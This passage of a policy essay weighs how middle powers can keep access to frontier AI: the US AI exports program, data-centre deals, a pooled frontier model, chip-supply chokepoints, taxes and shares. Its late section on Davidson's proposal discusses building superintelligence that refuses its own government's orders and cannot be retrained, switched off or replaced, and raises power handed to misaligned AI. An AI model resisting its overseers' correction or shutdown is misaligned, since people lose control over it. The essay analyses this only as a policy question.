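Hardware with less American content can still qualify, which may be necessary because so much hardware comes from Taiwan and Mexico. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it, but no Chinese open model can. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can supply the main hardware or the model, though only for its home market. This exception would let a French developer provide the model in a package for France, but not in one for Brazil.

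These conditions apply mainly to sellers. The call for proposals doesn't require a buyer to stop using Huawei elsewhere, change its taxes or support American foreign policy. But it favours packages for markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country such as China, so the first concession the United States seeks is the purchase itself.

A chosen package may get help from diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals for government financing, but the department doesn't promise to approve a licence or a loan. Faster review could be valuable in Brazil, Malaysia and the other countries on the new licensing list, so a Brazilian buyer now has one more reason to choose a package that Washington supports. The department announced the first approved packages one day after it released the licensing rule, though the timing doesn't show that it planned the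 two together.

American companies were keen to take part. The department received three times as many applications as it had expected, though officials worried about having too few staff for their growing trade work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). A second phase opened on 30 November. It lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

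The number of groups is a poor guide to sales, because applicants didn't need to name a buyer. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the program to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If Microsoft would have sold the same cloud service to the same ministry without help, the program adds nothing to American income or influence. The program could make a difference where a government chooses an American supplier over a Chinese one because of a cheap loan or a quick licence.

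## What buying countries can do to protect themselves

The best protection for a country that buys AI depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four possible worlds, which differ in how fast the best models improve and in the size of the frontier premium.

| | Small premium | Large premium |
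|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage: spread cheap models through the economy | Tiered Access: get good terms from the suppliers |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die: reorganise firms and government quickly | Chokepoint World: control something the United States needs |

Carnegie defines Chokepoint World by fast progress and a large premium. The positions of the other three scenarios, and the strategies beside them, are inferred from the scenarios' names and those two variables.

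Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for buyers. In it, a few developers have AI that nobody can easily copy, the gap between American and Chinese systems grows quickly, and Washington has the motive and the means to keep the best models from other countries. A buying country's best hope may then be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think such a position is useful in almost every scenario, so it is reasonable to pursue one before anyone knows which scenario will occur.

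If progress comes from ever more computing power, it will tend to be fast and to favour the country with the most chips. The measured premium of a few months doesn't yet look like Chokepoint World. If it stays that small, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) gives the more useful advice, which is that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

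The main defences differ a lot in cost and speed:

| Defence | Cost | Time needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host data centres in return for access | Land, power and political effort | 2 to 3.5 years | Washington forbids foreign access |
| Build an allied frontier model | About $500 billion | At least 2 years | The premium is small, or chips are withheld |
| Share an open model just behind the frontier | Disputed | Unknown | The premium is large and the best models are hidden |
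| Threaten to withhold chip-making inputs | Low until someone carries it out | Years to build, quick to use | The leader can make the inputs itself |
| Turn to Chinese suppliers | Security risks, American retaliation | Days for a model, years for data centres | Chinese AI falls far behind or closes |
| Buy shares in AI companies | Tens of billions of dollars | Days | Washington cuts off access |
| Tax AI use | Little to set up | Months | Suppliers earn little rent, or Washington retaliates |

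### Data centres in return for access

Frontier developers are short of computing power, so a country with spare land and electricity has something to offer them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht suggests hosting a large data centre in return for a written promise that the country's market will get new models on the same terms as the American one. He thinks a gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could probably win that promise if it were available within one to two years. He favours negotiating with the developer instead of the US government, which tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals. A developer with billions invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby against cutting off its host countries.

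Speed is the most valuable thing a host country can offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. If the cost rises in proportion to size, opening a one-gigawatt site a year sooner is worth about $5.5 billion to its owner, so the host can ask for something in return for speed.

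Many of the countries that want this bargain build slowly. Getting chips running after a project is approved takes about 22 months in the UAE (leaving aside the war in Iran), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits over subsidies, which have to be very large to change where companies build.

Hosting brings in construction work and tax revenue even if the promise of access proves worthless. But when Leicht gave the interview in mid-2026, he knew of no deal that included such a promise. The UAE had struggled to get permission to import chips at all, so it was in no position to ask for more. OpenAI had partly withdrawn from a project in Norway, which became a Microsoft data centre, and from one in Britain, where it cited energy prices and copyright rules.

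A contract also can't oblige an American company to defy an export order. Leicht points out that the June shutdown wouldn't have broken a promise of equal access, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. But the order covered only foreigners, so it was partly an accident that Americans lost access.

For restricted models such as Mythos, Leicht expects a country's security standards to matter more than its data centres. Companies would have to satisfy Washington about their defences and their ties to China. His interviewer, Tom Reed, mentions a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials linked to China.

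### Would factories give Europe leverage?

Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" extends the bargain from data centres to manufacturing. As Caffarra (2026) describes it in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, American developers would supply the models, and European companies would supply industrial data, expertise and factories. Governments would use subsidies and looser rules on industrial data to encourage joint ventures. Allies would then share in the growth and gain leverage over American AI companies, which would also depend on them.

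The idea makes some economic sense, because a new medicine designed by AI still has to be tested and manufactured. It may also win political support more easily. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, thinks German voters would rather support making industrial components with American AI than building AI models, because making components keeps the industries they are proud of.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, calls the result "vassalage with a bow on top". A month later, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) argued that income goes to whoever has more bargaining power, and that bargaining power depends on the alternatives each side has. A factory built around one developer's model and one cloud company's computers no longer has any. She thinks a contract won't protect it because long-term contracts are almost never enforceable once circumstances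 change. The model would also need to see the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins, and she doubts that this information would stay in Europe.

She cites Europe's experience with digital platforms as a precedent. European businesses expected fair terms from app stores because the stores needed apps. But there were two stores and two million apps, so the stores could do without any single app.

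Garicano and Saa-Requejo, by contrast, say a customer can replace a model by changing a setting. How far each view applies depends on how a company installs the model. Suppose the German machine-tool maker runs 20,000 tasks a year, and rebuilding its systems around another model would cost 1 million euros. Over five years, that is 10 euros per task, so the supplier can charge about 10 euros more per task than it could before the firm committed to its model. If the firm keeps its data and software connections in a form that other models can use, and switching costs 100,000 euros, the supplier can charge only about 1 euro more.

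Caffarra's warning applies most strongly when the model, the cloud service and the factory's software come as one package. A government that subsidises a joint venture could require the venture to keep a second model in working order. This would weaken the American partner's hold over the venture, though it might also make the partner less willing to invest. Caffarra wants Europe to own its infrastructure, and she points to the open-weight models that European companies are already adopting.

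### A frontier model of their own

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, works out what it would cost a group of democracies to build a model as good as the best American ones:

| Item | $ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to limit public opposition, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American developers | 65 |
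| Buying much of the existing industry, including firms such as Mistral | 25 |
| Computing until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI agents to help with the early research | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht says his figures could be far off but are probably of the right order of magnitude. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, since Britain, Japan and South Korea seem too attached to their bilateral relations with Washington to join reliably. By Davidson's figures, those first members produce about 18.5 percent of world output, or roughly $22 trillion a year. The project would cost them about 0.6 percent of their output each year.

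That could be worth paying as insurance. In the earlier example, a cut-off cost a country 20 percent of one year's GDP in total. The project costs about 2.3 percent of one year's GDP, so it pays for itself if the chance that a cut-off happens and the project prevents the harm is at least about one in nine. For example, a one in three chance of a cut-off and a one in three chance that the project would then prevent the harm would be about enough. This ignores the value of the resulting company, which the governments would own.

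The project might not work. It would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. It would need to hire researchers before AI developers become so secretive that staff who change jobs no longer spread their methods. Washington could also try to get a member to leave by offering it data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht would therefore have members pay most of their contributions at the start, with no way to withdraw them.

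He thinks the project might release a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well. In mid-2026, he estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, which would put it at around $600 billion now.

Leicht doesn't expect this to happen, and he still prefers trading data centres and industrial capacity for access. He describes the project because he thinks it is the only dependable protection if frontier AI matters enormously and the United States remains unreliable. If either assumption is wrong, most of the money is wasted. guywj replies in *The Future's Not Set* that an all-or-nothing plan may discourage governments from taking a smaller joint step first. AI could also split into specialised models and hardware, which would make it a mistake to spend so heavily on one general model.

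### A shared model just behind the frontier

Garicano and Saa-Requejo make a less ambitious proposal, in which middle powers would pool money and talent to build an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the best. The model would limit what American developers can charge, and it would still be available if the US government rationed access to American models or one company took over the market. Otherwise, the model's computing cluster would serve as ordinary infrastructure.

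They consider this affordable because a follower can spend much less than the leaders. American private investment in AI was $286 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, whose models are only months behind. The comparison somewhat understates what a follower needs, because it leaves out Chinese government money and whatever Chinese developers gained from distillation.

Leicht doubts that a follower can be both cheap and dependable. If it does all its own research, it will spend nearly as much as a leader and have a worse model to sell. Learning from the leaders' products would cost less, but if Washington hid the best models, the follower would have nothing to learn from. If access stays open, Leicht would rather import American models and spend the money on using them well.

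His last point leaves out that an open model limits what American companies can charge, but Chinese open models already do this at no cost to European taxpayers. A shared model would therefore be most useful if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, or if security rules kept European companies from using them. Governments might reasonably pay for a small version now to have a team and a cluster ready to expand.

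The United States might object even to this. If the follower stayed four months behind, Leicht says, every dangerous ability of an American model would be available to terrorists within four months. The follower would also undercut American developers' sales.

### Dutch machines and Korean memory

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, one of which is to specialise in part of the supply chain. The Netherlands already does this with ASML's lithography machines, and South Korea does it with memory chips.

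Leicht thinks chokepoints are of limited use under normal conditions. In his project they would serve as a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped chip sales to the coalition, the coalition would restrict the machines, materials and memory that American companies need. This is a modest demand, because the coalition would only be asking Washington to let Nvidia keep selling to a willing customer, and Nvidia would probably lobby for the same outcome.

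Of the two best-known chokepoints, memory would take effect faster than lithography. If supplies of new lithography machines stopped, American data centres would stay on and existing chip factories would keep running, at least until they needed parts and service, so the main effect would be on production a year or more later. Every AI chip contains memory, so a stoppage there would affect Nvidia as soon as stocks ran low. The country that can make the quicker threat is therefore South Korea, which depends on the United States for defence and has joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

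Washington could retaliate too, since ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources developed in San Diego. The Netherlands would also bear most of the cost of a stoppage, while every member of the coalition would share the benefit, so the others would probably have to compensate it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for partnerships built on such complementary strengths, but a partnership needs far more commitment to carry out a costly threat than to share research.

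In the longer run, a country with much better AI might learn to make the machines and memory itself. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that leading powers will continue to depend on outside resources and partners, even as the gap between them and middle powers grows. Davidson considers kill switches in case the United States does become independent. Allies that traded chips for access to frontier AI would be able to destroy American data centres if the United States later withdrew that access. He sees this as a demand to make much later, after governments have recognised how powerful AI has become.

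### China as the alternative

In Forethought, Davidson proposes that middle powers start by helping the United States compete with China, through chip supplies and diplomatic and military backing, and ask for continued access to frontier AI in return. But the United States has little reason to agree if they would help anyway. He therefore wants them to be able to turn to China, the only other source of frontier AI, and ultimately to threaten to sell chips and semiconductor equipment to China instead. He accepts that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

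Threatening to turn to Chinese suppliers could also reduce the access to American models that the threat is meant to protect, because the closer a country's companies get to those suppliers, the harder it is for them to qualify for restricted American models. China also has less to offer in Chokepoint World, where access matters most, because its AI is falling further behind.

Downloading Chinese open-weight models is a milder version of the same defence. It provokes less retaliation, and in the earlier example, a good open model meant Washington could extract concessions worth 3 percent of GDP instead of 8 percent. But downloading models doesn't solve the shortage of chips. Leicht worries in *The Awareness Gap* that governments that fail to secure computing power in time will later accept Chinese-built infrastructure and become locked into Chinese systems. They would then depend on China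 instead of the United States, perhaps on worse terms because they were in a hurry.

### Shares and taxes

Davidson also suggests that middle powers invest billions, or even trillions, in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Shares bought on the stock market don't come with that guarantee, so a government would have to negotiate it as a condition of investing when a company needs new capital.

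Ordinary shares can still protect a country's income. Suppose Germany provides 3 percent of a developer's revenue and owns 3 percent of its shares, a stake that would cost $45 billion at Sacra's valuation of Anthropic. If the developer raises prices for everyone, Germany pays 3 percent of the extra profit and, before tax, gets 3 percent of it back. But if the developer raises prices only in Germany, Germany recovers 3 cents of each extra euro. If the developer cuts Germany off, Germany still gets dividends but loses access to the AI.

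A tax on AI use can recover rent as well, if the government designs it carefully. In the earlier example, the German firm would pay up to 35 euros for the best model because a cheaper open model was its next best option. Suppose the American supplier charges the full 35, and Germany introduces a tax of 5 euros per task:

| What Germany taxes | Firm pays | Supplier keeps | Treasury gets |
|---|---|---|---|
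| Nothing | €35 | €35 | 0 |
| Only the American model | €35 | €30 | €5 |
| All AI models | €40 | €35 | €5 |

A tax on only the American model falls on its supplier, because the German firm would switch to the alternative if its total cost rose above 35 euros. If the tax covered every model, the alternative would become more expensive too, and the German firm would pay the tax. If competition had already pushed the American price close to cost, even a tax on only the American model would fall mostly on German users and discourage adoption.

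The tax that works best economically is therefore the one Washington would most readily call discrimination. Canada dropped a digital tax under threat of tariffs, and Malaysia promised never to introduce one. A general tax on profits or consumption is safer diplomatically. It can pay for retraining or benefits if AI reduces wages, but it doesn't move much income back from American suppliers.

### What governments have done so far

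By October 2026, Winter-Levy and his co-authors found governments pursuing many strategies: building their own models, seeking a chokepoint, encouraging adoption, or betting on new kinds of AI. Few were planning for the full range of possible futures, and many had not yet taken serious action.

South Korea is backing a large state-led effort to build its own AI industry, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the UAE's G42 is investing heavily in data centres. Britain's Sovereign AI unit invests in companies much like a venture fund. The European Union has moved slowly. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "AI Gigafactories", which are large computing clusters, but a year later nobody had begun construction. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December.

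Companies have done some of the pooling themselves, through an April 2026 deal between the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Leicht's frontier project and the shared model proposed by Garicano and Saa-Requejo would require governments to combine budgets on a far larger scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. So far, middle powers' most visible joint commitments on AI are those they have signed with Washington.

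### A superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries

The defences above might all fail if the United States developed superintelligence first. As a backup, Davidson proposes that middle powers use whatever leverage they still have to insist that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or otherwise override their sovereignty.

The United States could still outgrow everyone else. Citizens of other countries would lose relative power, but they could be very rich in absolute terms and live without American interference. Davidson also considers a stronger version, in which the AI ensures that other countries keep equal access to frontier models, which might also keep them from falling behind economically.

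The optimistic argument is that the United States would lose little from this. It would give up the ability to conquer countries that it presumably doesn't want to conquer. In return, those countries would cooperate economically and have no reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Davidson thinks middle powers should keep nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, mainly to strengthen their position in this negotiation.

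Davidson has serious doubts about building such a promise into an AI. It would bind the United States only if the government couldn't retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a more powerful one or destroy the data centres where it runs. Americans would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which he expects many of them to regard as insane. Other countries would also have trouble checking the promise. Besides inspecting how developers trained the model, they would need to know whether people and other AI systems could together overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

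He thinks the realistic route is for governments to gradually give more control to AI that respects other countries. There would be no clear moment at which people lose the ability to take that control back, and so no clear moment at which a foreign government could rely on the arrangement. As more practical first steps, he suggests that middle powers demand to see the rules that govern powerful AI inside the US government and argue that military AI should obey international law. These steps would be worthwhile even if nobody ever found a way to make a promise binding. He wants governments to start early, since their leverage shrinks as the American lead grows.

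### Why the United States might share, and whether it should

The United States has its own reasons to offer other countries good terms. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the US lead in frontier AI gives Washington a short and probably shrinking period to influence how the technology spreads. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Countries with nothing to gain from AI might also try to slow it down, as Leicht warns, or let China build their systems.

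Sharing is worthwhile for the United States if it costs less than losing its allies' cooperation would. In the earlier example, AI raised American income from 25 to 70. If excluded allies withheld chip-making equipment and held American income to 60, the United States would gain by giving them anything less than 10 to prevent this. But this reasoning applies only while the United States needs its allies. A government that expected to become self-sufficient soon might prefer to wait rather than share.

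Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits he is biased, also suggests that strong middle powers might be good for the world. If one country dominates and its political system fails, the failure is global. Several middle powers seem to him to be more stable democracies than the United States, and they would have an interest in keeping the United States democratic and its AI market competitive. They could try different ways of governing after AGI, and they might press both the United States and China to slow reckless development. He also thinks countries that have to bargain with each other tend to justify their demands with ethical arguments, which may lead to better agreements.

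But he thinks a world where more countries are powerful is more likely to go to war. Rivals may race to build dangerous technology or hand power to AI that doesn't share human goals, and they may find it harder to prevent the misuse of things like biological weapons. Alerting governments to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

The danger of a race is greatest if middle powers build frontier AI themselves. Davidson advises against this because he doubts they could catch up. Countries that protect themselves with access agreements, factories and chipmaking machines add fewer competitors to the race than Leicht's project would, but they still depend on a supplier that might stop needing what they sell.
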